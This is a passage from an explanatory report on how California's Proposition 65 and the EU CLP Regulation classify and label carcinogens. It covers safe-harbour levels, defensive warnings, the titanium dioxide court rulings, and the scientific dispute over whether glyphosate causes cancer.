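| 0.0007 ÷ potency, in milligrams per day | 1.129 | 0.000156 |
| The same in micrograms per day | 1,129 | 0.156 |
| Official level, in micrograms per day | 1,100 | 0.2 |

Both official levels were still in force in 2026, but they are less precise than they look. The glyphosate level depends on tumours in four mice given a daily dose that was, relative to body weight, more than 60,000 times what the level allows a person. Rounding affects the acrylamide level more, since going from 0.156 to 0.2 raises the permitted amount by 29 percent.

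The formula can filter out most of the warnings for a weak carcinogen, but far fewer for acrylamide. If a snack contains 300 micrograms of acrylamide per kilogram, less than a gram of the snack contains the whole daily allowance.

When California listed acrylamide in 1990, the concern was about workers. In April 2002 Swedish researchers announced that it was present in many ordinary foods, and lawsuits soon followed in California over french fries and other fried or baked products. The FDA wrote to the state with concerns about how the state might respond. OEHHA asked its cancer committee in 2003 whether to update the level, and OEHHA's *Acrylamide NSRL* (2005) continued that work, but the level remained 0.2. A listing can thus have a much wider effect when chemists find the substance somewhere new, even though the evidence that it causes cancer has not changed.

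### Why firms warn when they may not need to

Someone who sues has to show that the business exposed people to a listed chemical without a warning. The business then has to prove that the exposure was below the level that requires a warning, using evidence comparable in scientific quality to the evidence behind the listing. That means measuring how much of the chemical is in the product and estimating how much of it reaches an average user.

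An official level makes this easier, but many chemicals do not have one, so the business must calculate its own. OEHHA acknowledges that some businesses cannot afford to. Its incoming director, Kristina Thayer, hopes to increase the office's capacity to set levels (DeMuro, 2025, *What does California's new OEHHA director envision for Prop 65*).

A business that loses a Proposition 65 case faces penalties of up to $2,500 a day for each violation, so a violation that lasts a year could cost $912,500. Private citizens and groups can sue in the public interest if they give 60 days' notice and no public prosecutor takes up the case. They keep a quarter of any civil penalty and can usually recover their lawyers' fees.

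If somebody sues after a year, a firm that is 95 percent sure it could prove its product exempt still faces up to about $46,000 in expected penalties from the 5 percent chance of losing. It must also pay its own lawyers and toxicologists, even if it wins. Courts can impose less than the maximum, but a printed warning costs very little and Proposition 65 has no penalty for warning needlessly, so warning is often the sensible commercial decision.

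In practice, then, the threshold for warning is lower than the statutory one. The legal limit is a risk of one in 100,000, but a firm that cannot cheaply prove its product falls below that limit has reason to warn at almost any exposure. The exemption was supposed to filter out trivial risks, but it works best for large companies whose products are easy to test. The public sees many warnings about exposures that nobody has measured, which contributes to the warning fatigue discussed in a later section.

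### What the warnings say

A business may write its own warning, but if it uses the state's approved wording, nobody can successfully sue it over an unclear warning. The standard product warning has a yellow triangle with an exclamation mark and the word "WARNING". It states that the product can expose the reader to a named chemical "known to the State of California to cause cancer" and gives the address of a state website.

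A short version of the warning was meant for small packages, but firms used it much more widely. Shah (2022) quotes the text as just "WARNING: Cancer" and the website. It did not name a chemical, so a business could print it on everything without finding out what its products contained. Under rules that took effect in January 2025, the short version must name at least one listed chemical, for example after the words "Cancer risk from exposure to". Firms may keep using the old text until January 2028. The change should help shoppers who want to know more, and it makes blanket labelling a little harder because someone has to identify a chemical first.

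Neither version of the warning indicates how strong the evidence is. IARC classified glyphosate as "probably" carcinogenic, but the standard warning would say it is "known" to cause cancer. The same verb is used for tobacco smoke, which has decades of human evidence against it, and for a chemical found to cause tumours in two species of rodent. The wording also omits the size of the risk, even though the state calculates potency for many chemicals and could rank them by it.

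OEHHA has tried to restore some of this detail for glyphosate. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2022) sets out a special warning that mentions both the EPA's conclusion that glyphosate is not likely to be carcinogenic to humans and other authorities' agreement. Shah counted 74 more words in this warning than in the old short form. It describes the evidence much more fairly, but few people will read a paragraph on a bottle of weedkiller. Federal courts have blocked the glyphosate warning on free speech grounds.

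### Effects on exposure

A warning can reduce harm by changing what people buy, or by leading manufacturers to remove the chemical to avoid the warning. The best evidence on whether exposures have fallen comes from Knox and colleagues, who used a national health survey that examines about 5,000 people a year and measures chemicals in the blood and urine of some of them. They analysed data on 37 chemicals from 1999 to 2016, including 11 that California listed during those years.

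For those 11, they compared the change in Californians' levels after listing with the change in the rest of the country, adjusting for age, sex, income and ethnicity. Levels of six fell nationwide: three phthalates (used to soften plastics), the plastics chemical bisphenol A (BPA), chloroform and toluene. The average change in California did not differ significantly from the change elsewhere for any of the 11.

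Proposition 65 may have persuaded manufacturers to reformulate, which would lower levels everywhere because they seldom make a separate product for California, or it may have had no effect. The comparison would show no difference in either case. Other facts in the study support the second explanation. Of the 15 chemicals that California had not listed by the end of the period, 11 also declined, probably because the survey mostly covers chemicals that already worry people. Three of the six listed chemicals that declined had been on the list since 1991 or earlier for a different kind of harm, so their "before" period did not predate their first listing. Knox and colleagues also think that the declines in chloroform and toluene may have preceded the listings they examined.

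The evidence that Proposition 65 has an effect is stronger for particular chemicals. California listed the phthalate DEHP for a second time in 2003, and companies later settled enforcement suits by agreeing to reformulate their products. Knox and colleagues consider Proposition 65's influence clear in this case.

Interviews with companies also suggest that the law changes what manufacturers do. Silent Spring Institute's *Companies quietly switching out toxic product ingredients in response to California law* describes 32 interviews with business leaders at large manufacturers and retailers. Of the interviewees, 78 percent said that Proposition 65 had prompted businesses to reformulate. Among the manufacturers, 81 percent used the list to decide which chemicals to avoid, and 63 percent said that it also led them to reformulate products sold outside California. One of the researchers said in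 a statement quoted in The Hill's *California disclosure law prompting manufacturers to shift away from toxic compounds* that companies would rather remove a listed chemical than post a warning about it.

Thirty-two interviews cannot show how common this is across the economy, and executives may like to describe themselves as careful about chemicals. Still, they have little reason to credit a law that exposes them to lawsuits. Silent Spring Institute's *People's exposure to toxic chemicals declined in the U.S* discloses that payments in Proposition 65 enforcement cases partly funded the exposure study.

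California's account is more confident than the research justifies. OEHHA's *Informing Californians Choices and Reducing Chemical Exposures* describes the two studies as confirming the law's positive impact and lists chloroform and toluene among the clearest successes. The interviews are reasonable evidence that firms reformulate, but neither study shows how much Proposition 65 has reduced people's overall exposure, let alone how many cancers it has prevented.

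Firms that reformulate may replace a listed chemical with a similar unlisted one. Median levels of BPA fell by 15 percent between the 2013–14 and 2015–16 surveys, while levels of bisphenol S, a similar unlisted chemical, rose by 20 percent. Levels of one listed phthalate also fell as an unlisted relative became more common. If the substitute is safer, the public benefits even if the original warning was a false alarm. But a chemical may be unlisted only because few scientists have tested it, and Proposition 65 gives a company that wants to avoid a warning no reason to find out whether it is safe.

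## How European Union law classifies and labels chemicals on incomplete evidence

European Union law requires weaker wording when the evidence is weaker, whereas California's standard warning uses the word "known" for every listed carcinogen, however weak the evidence. The EU rules are in *Regulation (EC) No 1272/2008 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008), called the CLP Regulation because it governs the classification, labelling and packaging of chemicals. Its purpose, under Article 1, is a high level of protection. It covers substances such as solvents and mixtures such as paint and glue, but finished food, medicines and cosmetics have their own laws.

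### Three categories of carcinogen

The legal criteria, reproduced in reachonline.eu's *Classification criteria for substances*, divide carcinogens into two categories and the upper category into two subcategories. CNRS's *Carcinogens, Germ Cell Mutagens, Reproductive Toxicants* (2025), a French guide to the regulation, lists the words that go on the label. The last column of the table, taken from reachonline.eu's *Classification criteria for mixtures*, gives the concentration at which a mixture containing the substance needs the same classification.

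| Category | Usual evidence | Label | Share of a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, known human carcinogen | Human studies that establish causation | "Danger", "May cause cancer" | 0.1 percent |
| 1B, presumed human carcinogen | Sufficient evidence in animals | "Danger", "May cause cancer" | 0.1 percent |
| 2, suspected human carcinogen | Limited evidence in humans or in animals | "Warning", "Suspected of causing cancer" | 1 percent |

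EU law defines "sufficient" and "limited" evidence as IARC does, but classifies chemicals differently on that evidence. Sufficient evidence in animals, without supporting evidence from humans or human cells, normally puts an agent in IARC's Group 2B, "possibly carcinogenic". In the EU, the same evidence can put it in Category 1B, which has the same label as asbestos. Limited evidence in animals alone would usually leave an agent in IARC's Group 3, but in the EU it can be enough for Category 2 and a warning.

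Vinyl acetate shows what the extra category is for. After the styrene ruling, California could not list the chemical on IARC's limited evidence from animals. The EU puts it in Category 2, and drums of it carry the words "Suspected of causing cancer". EU regulators could therefore warn of a suspected hazard, while California's judges had to choose between a warning that overstated the evidence and no warning.

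The wording is less informative at the top of the scale. "May cause cancer" covers both asbestos, which certainly does, and substances that have caused tumours only in rodents. In ordinary English, "may cause" is hardly stronger than "suspected of causing", and a shopper might well misjudge which phrase indicates stronger evidence. The signal words "Danger" and "Warning" help a little, at least for people who know that "Danger" is more serious.

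To decide whether to classify a substance as a carcinogen, regulators must judge the weight of evidence, which means considering all the relevant studies together, by quality and consistency. Tumours at several sites, in both sexes or in more than one species increase the level of concern. Concern falls if the tumour is one that the test animals often develop anyway, if the doses were high enough to poison them in other ways, or if the mechanism does not operate in humans. Regulators may also move a substance up to Category 1B, case by case, if there is limited evidence in both humans and animals. They can classify an untested substance if a chemically similar one causes tumours and there is substantial other support, such as evidence that the body breaks both down into the same products. The legal text gives certain dyes related to benzidine as an example.

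The criteria are also designed so that lowering the level of concern generally takes more complete information than raising it. This makes false alarms more likely and missed hazards less likely. People who read only the label will not notice this effect, because it arises within the scientific assessment.

Until 2012, the US workplace rule on chemical hazards required a warning if a single well-conducted study found a statistically significant harmful effect. That year the Occupational Safety and Health Administration adopted the United Nations' labelling system, on which the EU's CLP Regulation is also based, and began classifying hazards by the weight of evidence.

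### What the concentration limits do

Like IARC's grades, EU classification concerns only hazard, as CNRS notes. Quantity matters only in the concentration limits, which apply to the amount of the carcinogen in the product. That can be very different from the amount that enters the user's body.

The concentration limits for labelling are ten times stricter for Category 1 than for Category 2. A kilogram of glue needs the "Danger" label once it contains a gram of a Category 1B carcinogen, but it can contain almost ten grams of a Category 2 carcinogen before it needs the "Warning" label. Between 0.1 and 1 percent of a Category 2 carcinogen, the supplier does not have to use that label for the carcinogen but must still provide a safety data sheet to those entitled to ask for one. Substances that cause genetic mutations have the same limits as carcinogens, while those that damage fertility or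 unborn children have limits of 0.3 percent for Category 1 and 3 percent for Category 2.

These general limits take no account of potency, although the Commission can set a specific limit for a particular substance. For example, a glue containing 0.05 percent acrylamide, a Category 1B carcinogen, would need no cancer label under the general limit. One gram of the glue would contain 500 micrograms of acrylamide, or 2,500 times the daily exposure that California exempts, though not all of it would necessarily reach the user. A weak carcinogen at 0.2 percent would need the label even if nobody could absorb enough of it to matter.

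The imaginary varnish preservative tavoline, which caused tumours in rats in two careful studies, would probably be in Category 1B. If it made up 0.1 percent of the varnish, every tin would need the "Danger" label, whether in a hardware shop or a factory. Under California's exposure exemption, a hobbyist's tin would not need a warning. The EU rule means that some people who face almost no risk see a warning, but a manufacturer can apply it by checking a recipe, without paying toxicologists to estimate how much varnish people inhale. Firms also have much less reason to add the defensive warnings that are common in California, because a firm that knows its ingredients usually knows whether it needs a label.

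### How a classification becomes binding

Suppliers must classify most substances themselves, using the information available to them. They do not have to run new animal tests for health hazards. Two companies can interpret the same studies differently and label the same chemical differently. For the most serious hazards, including cancer, the EU can set a harmonised classification that binds every supplier.

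The process usually starts when a national authority sends a proposal to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). Companies can also submit proposals, and since a 2024 revision of the law the Commission can ask an EU agency to prepare one. ECHA publishes the proposal for comment. Its Committee for Risk Assessment, whose members are experts nominated by national governments, then has 18 months to give an opinion. For this opinion, the committee assesses only the chemical's hazard, not its risk.

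The Commission turns the opinion into law by adopting an act that adds the substance to Annex VI of the regulation. The European Parliament and the member states' governments can block the act but cannot rewrite it. Suppliers get time to change their labels. For example, an act the European Commission (2025) signed on 2 April 2025 becomes compulsory on 1 February 2027, though suppliers may follow it earlier.

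This process is much slower than California's listing of a chemical that IARC has classified, but it requires somebody within the EU system to judge the evidence. Manufacturers can then ask a court to review that judgement, as they did over titanium dioxide.

### The titanium dioxide case

Titanium dioxide is the white pigment in most paint and in many plastics, medicines and toys. In May 2016 the French agency for food, environmental and occupational health proposed classifying it as a Category 1B carcinogen when inhaled. The General Court of the European Union's *CWS Powder Coatings GmbH v European Commission* (2022) records that ECHA's committee agreed by consensus on the weaker Category 2 in September 2017, and that the Commission consulted the public on a draft in early 2019 and published the final act in February 2020.

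The classification covered powder in which at least 1 percent of the particles were no more than 10 micrometres across, small enough to breathe in. The Commission added a note explaining that the hazard arises when people inhale so much dust that their lungs can no longer clear it properly. It stated that this described the substance's toxicity and was not a criterion for classification.

The most important evidence came from a rat study that the German toxicologist Uwe Heinrich and colleagues published in 1995. Female rats breathed very fine titanium dioxide dust for 18 hours a day, five days a week, for up to two years. Lung tumours, some benign, developed in 32 of 100 exposed rats and in one of 217 unexposed rats.

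Such a large difference was unlikely to be chance, but its cause was disputed. Cells called macrophages normally remove dust from the lungs, but too much dust overwhelms them. The dust then builds up and causes chronic inflammation, which can lead to tumours. Many otherwise harmless dusts have this effect in rats. If the overload in Heinrich's rats was excessive, their tumours would be poor evidence about titanium dioxide, so ECHA's committee had to estimate how full of dust their lungs had been.

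The committee did this by calculating the volume of the dust, which is its mass divided by its density, using the density of single particles. But particles this small tend to clump together, and the gaps in a clump make it less dense than the particles themselves. If the clumps were half as dense, for example, the same mass of dust would fill twice the volume, and lungs that seemed to be 40 percent of the way to a complete breakdown of clearance would be at 80 percent.

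Manufacturers and users of the pigment sued, and in November 2022 the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, annulled the classification. *The General Court annuls the Commission Delegated Regulation of 2019* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2022) gives two reasons. The judges found that the committee had ignored the clumping, so its conclusion that the overload was acceptable was implausible. They also held that the law allows a carcinogen classification only for a substance with an "intrinsic property" to cause cancer, meaning a property it has in itself. The danger from titanium dioxide depended on the size, form and quantity of the particles, and the committee had called the hazard "non-intrinsic in a classical sense".

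France and the Commission appealed. In February 2025 Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, who advised the Court of Justice on the case, recommended overturning the judgment. Kila (2025), in *Titanium Dioxide*, quotes her view that courts "are not scientists and cannot become scientists". Ćapeta thought the committee had known about the clumping and had not ignored it, but had explained its choice of density badly. She also favoured reading "intrinsic properties" broadly enough to include hazards that come from a substance's form or physical state.

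The Court of Justice dismissed the appeals on 1 August 2025. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification of titanium* (2025), the General Court had gone too far by deciding which density was appropriate, which was a scientific question. But the annulment was right because the committee had not considered all the relevant factors. The committee had to consider the clumping when it settled on a density, even under scientific uncertainty, and Kila reports that the judges found nothing in its opinion to show that it had.

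In practice the difference between the two courts is small. To fault a committee for overlooking clumping, judges must first decide that clumping matters, which is also a scientific judgement, though an easy one. But the higher court's version leaves more to the scientists, because a committee could use the same density again if it explained why the clumps did not change the result. The ruling raises the standard of explanation more than the amount of evidence that a classification needs.

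The Court of Justice also rejected Ćapeta's argument that treating one study as decisive is inconsistent with a weight-of-evidence assessment. Regulators may give some studies more weight than others, and here they had relied heavily on one. The ruling seems right, because a dozen weak studies should not automatically outweigh a good one, but a regulator that relies on a single study needs to be sure it is sound.

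Kila, a lawyer at Fieldfisher, calls the judgment a significant win for industry, but the Court of Justice did not find that the powder is safe. IARC has listed titanium dioxide in Group 2B since 2006, based partly on the same rat data, and California has listed its airborne, breathable particles since 2011. The Court also did not decide what an "intrinsic property" is, because the General Court had added that part of its reasoning only for completeness. Germany's federal risk assessment institute (BfR) nonetheless highlighted the intrinsic-property objection in its account of the case, *ECJ upholds overturning of titanium dioxide’s classification as “probably carcinogenic when inhaled”*. The title also uses "probably" where the legal term is "suspected", so even specialists can overlook the distinctions between the EU's grades.

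The question the court left open is hard. A powder that causes tumours only in overloaded lungs is still a hazard, even if such overload is rare. The General Court's reading would make exposure a factor in classification, which is supposed to exclude it. But if almost any fine dust would have the same effect, a cancer label on this one pigment is misleading, because it suggests that a different white powder would be safer to breathe. A warning about breathing any dust would then fit the evidence better.

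EU law keeps an annulled regulation in force while an appeal is pending, so suppliers had to apply the classification from October 2021 until the final ruling. *Notice concerning the harmonised classification of titanium dioxide as Carcinogenic Category 2* (2025), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, confirmed in December that the classification no longer applied.

### The precautionary principle in the EU courts

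A Category 2 label is a precautionary measure because it warns people about a hazard that scientists only suspect. The EU treaties base environmental policy on the precautionary principle, and the courts have extended it to public health. The principle allows governments to protect people before the science is settled. In 1998 the Court of Justice upheld a ban on British beef exports during the BSE ("mad cow disease") crisis. It held that when a health risk is uncertain, EU institutions may act before it is fully clear whether the risk is real and how serious it is.

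*Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002) is the leading case on how much evidence this takes. Farmers were adding virginiamycin, an antibiotic made by Pfizer, to animal feed to make livestock grow faster. Denmark feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass their resistance to bacteria that infect people, making related human medicines useless. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition studied the Danish evidence and concluded there was no immediate risk to public health in Denmark. The EU's governments banned the additive anyway in December 1998, and Pfizer sued.

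The Court of First Instance (now the General Court) upheld the ban but set a minimum standard of evidence for precautionary measures. A purely hypothetical risk, based on scientifically unverified conjecture, does not justify such a measure. The risk need not be proved, but the scientific data available at the time must adequately support it. Governments must also obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow before they act.

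The court held that scientists assess how strong the evidence is and how serious the harm might be, and politicians then decide how much risk the public should accept. Politicians may depart from their advisers' conclusion if they give reasons of at least the same scientific quality. The court found that the European governments had done this by drawing on other expert reports and on parts of the committee's own analysis.

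Under *Pfizer*, therefore, the institutions may not act on pure speculation, but they need not wait for proof. They have wide discretion between those limits, and the court gave no probability at which a risk stops being hypothetical. That vagueness is hard to avoid, because the harm from antibiotic resistance could be very large and nobody could calculate how likely it was. Still, Pfizer could reasonably complain that a company cannot know in advance how much evidence will count as adequate.

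The precautionary principle mostly permits regulators to act, but sometimes it requires them to refuse approval. In 2007 the Court of First Instance annulled the EU's approval of the weedkiller paraquat after a challenge by Sweden. The judges held that solid evidence that reasonably raises doubts about a pesticide's safety is in principle enough to refuse approval, even if it does not resolve the scientific uncertainty.

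A ban can therefore need less evidence than a warning. In 2021 EFSA, the EU's food safety agency, could not rule out that titanium dioxide in food damages DNA, and it no longer considered the additive safe. The Commission banned it from food in 2022, and the ruling on the powder did not affect that ban. Food law requires good evidence that an additive is safe, so uncertainty counts against the manufacturer. Under the CLP Regulation it counts in the manufacturer's favour, because classification requires evidence that a substance is hazardous. Banning a substance because its safety is uncertain is easier to defend for a food colouring, which people can do without, than for a medicine.

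### When a classification leads to a ban

Other EU laws use CLP categories to decide what companies may sell. Under the pesticide regulation of 2009, the EU cannot normally approve an active ingredient in Category 1A or 1B for cancer, or for harm to fertility or unborn children, unless people's exposure to it is negligible in realistic conditions of use. This exception does not cover ingredients in those categories for heritable mutations. A separate, narrow exemption allows temporary approval of some excluded ingredients when farmers have no other way to deal with a serious danger to crops.

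For most pesticides, regulators estimate exposure and compare it with a safe level. Under the exclusions, they skip that step for the most serious hazards. A Category 2 carcinogen can still be approved if the risk assessment is satisfactory. The difference between a "presumed" and a "suspected" carcinogen therefore changes only a few words on a drum of solvent, but it can decide whether farmers may use a weedkiller. ECHA's committee found that glyphosate did not belong in any carcinogen category, so the exclusion did not apply to it.

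Cosmetics law is stricter in that it bans even a Category 2 carcinogen unless the EU's Scientific Committee on Consumer Safety finds its use safe.

Supporters of automatic exclusions argue that exposure estimates are often wrong and that regulators can spend years arguing over them while people keep using the product. An exclusion based on hazard is quicker and harder to lobby against. The disadvantage is that a threshold designed for labels then triggers a ban. This also gives manufacturers a strong reason to fight the classification, which makes it harder to give workers an honest warning.

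### New hazard classes and simpler labels

In 2023 the EU created hazard classes for several dangers that the older system did not cover, including endocrine disruptors, which cause harm by interfering with hormones. Their warnings are graded, like those for carcinogens. Category 1 substances carry the warning "May cause endocrine disruption in humans", and Category 2 substances carry "Suspected of causing endocrine disruption in humans". Category 1 requires evidence of an effect on the hormone system, evidence of harm, and a biologically plausible link between them.

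The other new classes cover substances that persist in the environment and either accumulate in living things or travel easily through water. Some of these classes require no evidence of toxicity. A substance counts as "very persistent and very mobile" if it breaks down very slowly, for example with a half-life of more than 60 days in fresh water, and binds so weakly to soil that it can spread into groundwater. Its label warns of very long-lasting contamination of water resources.

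Here the EU requires no evidence of harm because the contamination would be so hard to reverse. If such a chemical were found to be toxic 30 years from now, nobody could easily remove it from the groundwater. The label is accurate, since it describes contamination, not illness, but some buyers will still assume that the substance is poisonous.

Suppliers had until 1 November 2026 to apply the new classes to substances already on the market. They have until May 2028 to apply them to mixtures already on the market.

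While these classes were coming into force, the Commission decided that chemical law had become too burdensome. In July 2025 it proposed a simplification package that it expected to save industry at least €363 million a year. The package would relax label formatting rules, let companies move more information online and make it easier to obtain exemptions from the ban on carcinogens in cosmetics. Environmental groups objected most strongly to the cosmetics changes.

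Parliament and the member states first dealt with the most urgent part, a postponement. The 2024 revision of the CLP Regulation had introduced minimum letter sizes and tighter deadlines for updating labels. Some of these requirements were due to apply from July 2026, and legislators delayed them until January 2028. The permanent changes were in a separate bill, and the Commission's proposal for it did not change the evidence criteria for carcinogens.

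## Why scientific bodies disagree about glyphosate and cancer

The titanium dioxide dispute was mainly about one rat study. Experts disagree more about glyphosate, even though they have more than a dozen long-term animal studies and health records on tens of thousands of farmers. Glyphosate is the world's most widely used weedkiller and the active ingredient of Roundup, which Monsanto introduced in 1974.

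### The opposing findings

An IARC working group put glyphosate in Group 2A in March 2015. *Some Organophosphate Insecticides and Herbicides* (IARC, 2017) contains the full evaluation. The group found limited evidence that glyphosate causes cancer in humans, from studies linking it with non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the white blood cells. It found sufficient evidence that glyphosate causes cancer in animals, and strong evidence that it damages DNA and causes oxidative stress.

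Two such findings are normally enough for Group 2A, so glyphosate would probably stay in that group even if any one of them were rejected. Anyone who thinks the classification is badly wrong has to disagree with the working group about at least two kinds of evidence.

In 2017 the EPA concluded that glyphosate is "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans", and EPA's *Glyphosate* lists regulators in Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Japan that reached similar conclusions. The EU's Committee for Risk Assessment found in 2017 that the evidence did not meet the criteria for classifying glyphosate as a carcinogen, according to IFT's *European Chemicals Agency concludes glyphosate is not a carcinogen*. The committee reached the same conclusion in 2022, according to Speciality Chemicals Magazine's *RAC*. EFSA identified no critical concerns in its 2023 risk assessment, and the EU then renewed glyphosate's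 approval until December 2033.

### Whether they asked the same question

The EPA says it and IARC disagree because IARC assesses hazard while the EPA assesses risk. This is partly right, since the EPA's 2017 conclusion applied to doses relevant to human health risk assessment, which allowed the agency to discount tumours that appeared only at very high doses.

The explanation does not apply to the EU. Ryan and Rasenberg (2023), in *EU hazard classification of glyphosate*, write that the Committee for Risk Assessment first judges the hazard, and EFSA then combines that judgement with information about exposure. Both are officials at ECHA, to which the committee belongs. On their account, the committee answered the same question as IARC, using the same definitions of "limited" and "sufficient" evidence.

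If the committee had accepted IARC's grades, it would normally have put glyphosate in Category 1B. It did not place glyphosate even in Category 2, for suspected carcinogens. The distinction between hazard and risk therefore explains some of the EPA's disagreement with IARC but almost none of the committee's.

### Which studies they used

Regulators read manufacturers' confidential laboratory reports, which IARC's rules excluded. For example, IARC's monograph describes a two-year study of glyphosate fed to groups of 51 male and 51 female rats. Six females on the highest dose developed a malignant mammary tumour, compared with two in the control group. IARC's working group said it could not evaluate the study because the only public account, a review article, gave too little detail.

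The EPA says it used 15 animal cancer studies and IARC used eight. Many of the additional studies showed no increase in tumours, which makes an increase in one study look more like chance. But access to unpublished data cannot be the main explanation, because the mouse tumours that most influenced IARC also came from manufacturers' studies, whose results regulators had already made public.

The choice of studies mattered more for the evidence on DNA damage. In 2019 Charles Benbrook, an agricultural economist who has testified for people suing Monsanto, compared the tests that the EPA and IARC had relied on. The EPA had mostly used unpublished tests that manufacturers commissioned, 99 percent of which were negative. IARC had mostly used published studies, and 83 of 118 were positive. Neither set is a neutral sample, because manufacturers have an interest in negative results and journals publish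 positive ones more readily.

Many of the published tests also used Roundup or similar products rather than glyphosate alone. These products contain surfactants, soapy chemicals that help glyphosate get into leaves and can be more toxic to cells than glyphosate. The EPA concentrated on glyphosate itself. According to an IARC poster, the agency's human evidence came from people who used commercial mixtures, its animal evidence from pure glyphosate, and its mechanistic evidence from both.

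So the mixtures could explain why studies of farmers or of cells show more signs of harm than tests of the pure chemical, but they cannot explain why IARC and the regulators disagree about the animal studies. The mixtures still matter for a warning label because nobody sprays pure glyphosate. *Genotoxicity Assays Published since 2016 Shed New Light on the Oncogenic Potential* recommends that the EPA require most toxicity studies to cover widely sold products as well as their active ingredients.

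### How to count tumours in mice

Much of the disagreement comes from how each side decides whether a few extra tumours are due to chance. In the study behind California's exposure level, for example, four of the 50 male mice on the highest dose developed a cancer of the blood vessels, and none of the other 150 did.

One way to test this is a pairwise comparison of the highest-dose group with the 50 untreated mice. If glyphosate had no effect, each of the four tumours was equally likely to occur in any of these 100 mice, and the chance that all four would be in the treated group is:

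**(50 × 49 × 48 × 47) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98 × 97) ≈ 0.059**

Scientists usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5 percent of the time. For this result the figure is 5.9 percent, so it narrowly misses the threshold.

The alternative is a trend test, which uses all the groups and asks whether tumours become more common as the dose rises. There are now 200 mice in which the four tumours could have occurred:

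**(50 × 49 × 48 × 47) ÷ (200 × 199 × 198 × 197) ≈ 0.0036**

IARC's working group gave weight to trend tests, which check whether tumours become more common as the dose rises. By that test, the four tumours in one mouse study are significant by a wide margin, and the group also found a positive trend for rare kidney tumours in another mouse study. European assessors put more weight on pairwise comparisons, which compare each dosed group with the undosed controls.

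The regulators had other reasons for doubt. Similar tumours sometimes appear in untreated mice of the same strain, and several increases occurred only at doses so high that they might harm the animals in other ways. The studies also made many comparisons, some of which could be significant by chance. If researchers test 20 types of tumour in both sexes across 12 studies, they make 480 comparisons. Even if the chemical is harmless, a 5 percent cut-off could produce up to about 24 significant results, though fewer in practice, because many tumours are too rare to reach significance. IARC's defenders reply that a rare tumour found only in the animals on the highest dose is what a weak carcinogen would produce.

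Both approaches are reasonable, since trend tests detect weak effects better and scepticism about isolated results prevents false alarms. This difference in judgement is probably the main cause of the split, because it separates IARC even from the EU committee, which also judged hazard and had the public studies.

Some critics suspect that IARC's working group wanted to find that glyphosate causes cancer. An article on the Genetic Literacy Project, a website that supports agricultural biotechnology, describes a Reuters investigation that compared a draft of the animal chapter with the published version. Reuters found ten changes, each of which deleted a negative conclusion about whether glyphosate causes cancer or replaced it with a neutral or positive one, but could not establish who had made them. Working groups are supposed to revise their drafts, so the changes do not prove bias. IARC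 could defend them more easily if it had published the reasons for them.

### Studies of people who spray

The largest single study of glyphosate users is the Agricultural Health Study. Zimmer's *Long-term Study Finds That the Pesticide Glyphosate Does Not Cause Cancer* reports that it monitored nearly 90,000 people in Iowa and North Carolina. They were mostly farmers licensed to apply pesticides, and their spouses. The 2018 analysis by Andreotti and colleagues covered 54,251 licensed applicators, 83 percent of whom had used glyphosate.

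A year later, Zhang and colleagues published a meta-analysis that statistically combined that study's results with those of five case–control studies. Where they could, they used the most heavily exposed group from each study, reasoning that a real effect should be clearest there. Leon and colleagues (2019) pooled three cohorts with more than 300,000 farm workers in France, Norway and the United States. In the table, a relative risk of 1 means no difference in risk, and the range in brackets shows the uncertainty due to chance.

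| Analysis | Comparison | Relative risk of non-Hodgkin lymphoma |
|---|---|---|
| Agricultural Health Study | Heaviest-using quarter and people who never used it | 0.87 (0.64–1.20) |
| Agricultural Health Study | The same, counting only use at least 20 years earlier | 1.12 (0.83–1.51) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Most exposed and unexposed | 1.41 (1.13–1.75) |
| Leon and colleagues | Users and non-users | 0.95 (0.77–1.18) |

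The central estimate is that glyphosate raises the risk of lymphoma by 41 percent in the most exposed people, but the data fit anything from 13 to 75 percent. News reports often presented 41 percent as the maximum, saying that glyphosate raises the risk by "as much as" that figure, as Genetic Literacy Project's *Monsanto's Roundup weed killer boosts cancer risk* (2019) did.

Most of the increase comes from the case–control studies, which depend on people's memories of what they used. Patients who are looking for a cause may remember spraying better than healthy people do, which would exaggerate the link. The Agricultural Health Study avoids this problem because it recorded pesticide use before the cancers appeared. But farmers misjudge how much they used, and more than a third did not complete the follow-up questionnaire, so the researchers had to estimate their later use. Errors of this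 kind usually make a real effect look smaller.

Two findings in these cohorts keep them from fully ruling out a cancer risk. In the Agricultural Health Study, the heaviest users had 2.4 times the usual rate of acute myeloid leukaemia, but there were so few cases that chance could explain the difference. Leon and colleagues found no link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma overall, but they did find a 36 percent increase in its most common subtype, which was of borderline statistical significance.

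The 41 percent figure can also be used to test the EPA's explanation of its disagreement with IARC. About two in 100 Americans develop non-Hodgkin lymphoma. If glyphosate raised that rate by 41 percent among the heaviest users, it would cause about eight extra cases per 1,000 of them, roughly 800 times the risk that California exempts. No regulator could dismiss that as a hazard that poses little risk. The EPA must therefore doubt that the association is causal, which means that it disagrees with IARC about the evidence.

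### The rat study of 2025

The Ramazzini Institute, an independent cancer laboratory in Italy, published the most important new animal study in June 2025. The New Lede's *New study adds to evidence that glyphosate weed killer can cause cancer* (2025) quotes the researchers as calling it "solid and independent scientific evidence" of carcinogenicity. The study tested pure glyphosate, a European version of Roundup and an American product called RangerPro, each at 0.5, 5 and 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day. It divided 1,020 rats into nine treatment groups and a control group, each with 51 males and 51 females. Exposure began before birth, through the mothers' drinking water, and continued for two years.

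EHN's *New study links common weed killer glyphosate to several cancers* reports increased rates of rare tumours in rats, including leukaemia, even at the lowest dose, which equals the EU's acceptable daily intake. The study filled two gaps in earlier research, most of which tested only pure glyphosate and began with young adult rats.

The European Commission asked ECHA and EFSA to examine the raw data. EFSA's *1st Working Group meeting on Global Glyphosate Study* (2026) contains the agencies' questions and the institute's replies. The agencies pointed out that most increases were small and occurred at only one dose, sometimes the lowest. The institute replied that the upward trends were statistically significant and that small effects are expected at low doses. The pathologists who first examined the tissue knew which rats had received glyphosate, as the US National Toxicology Program recommends.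 Fiorella Belpoggi, a former employee of the institute, later checked 73 tumours, including every leukaemia, without knowing which rats had been treated.

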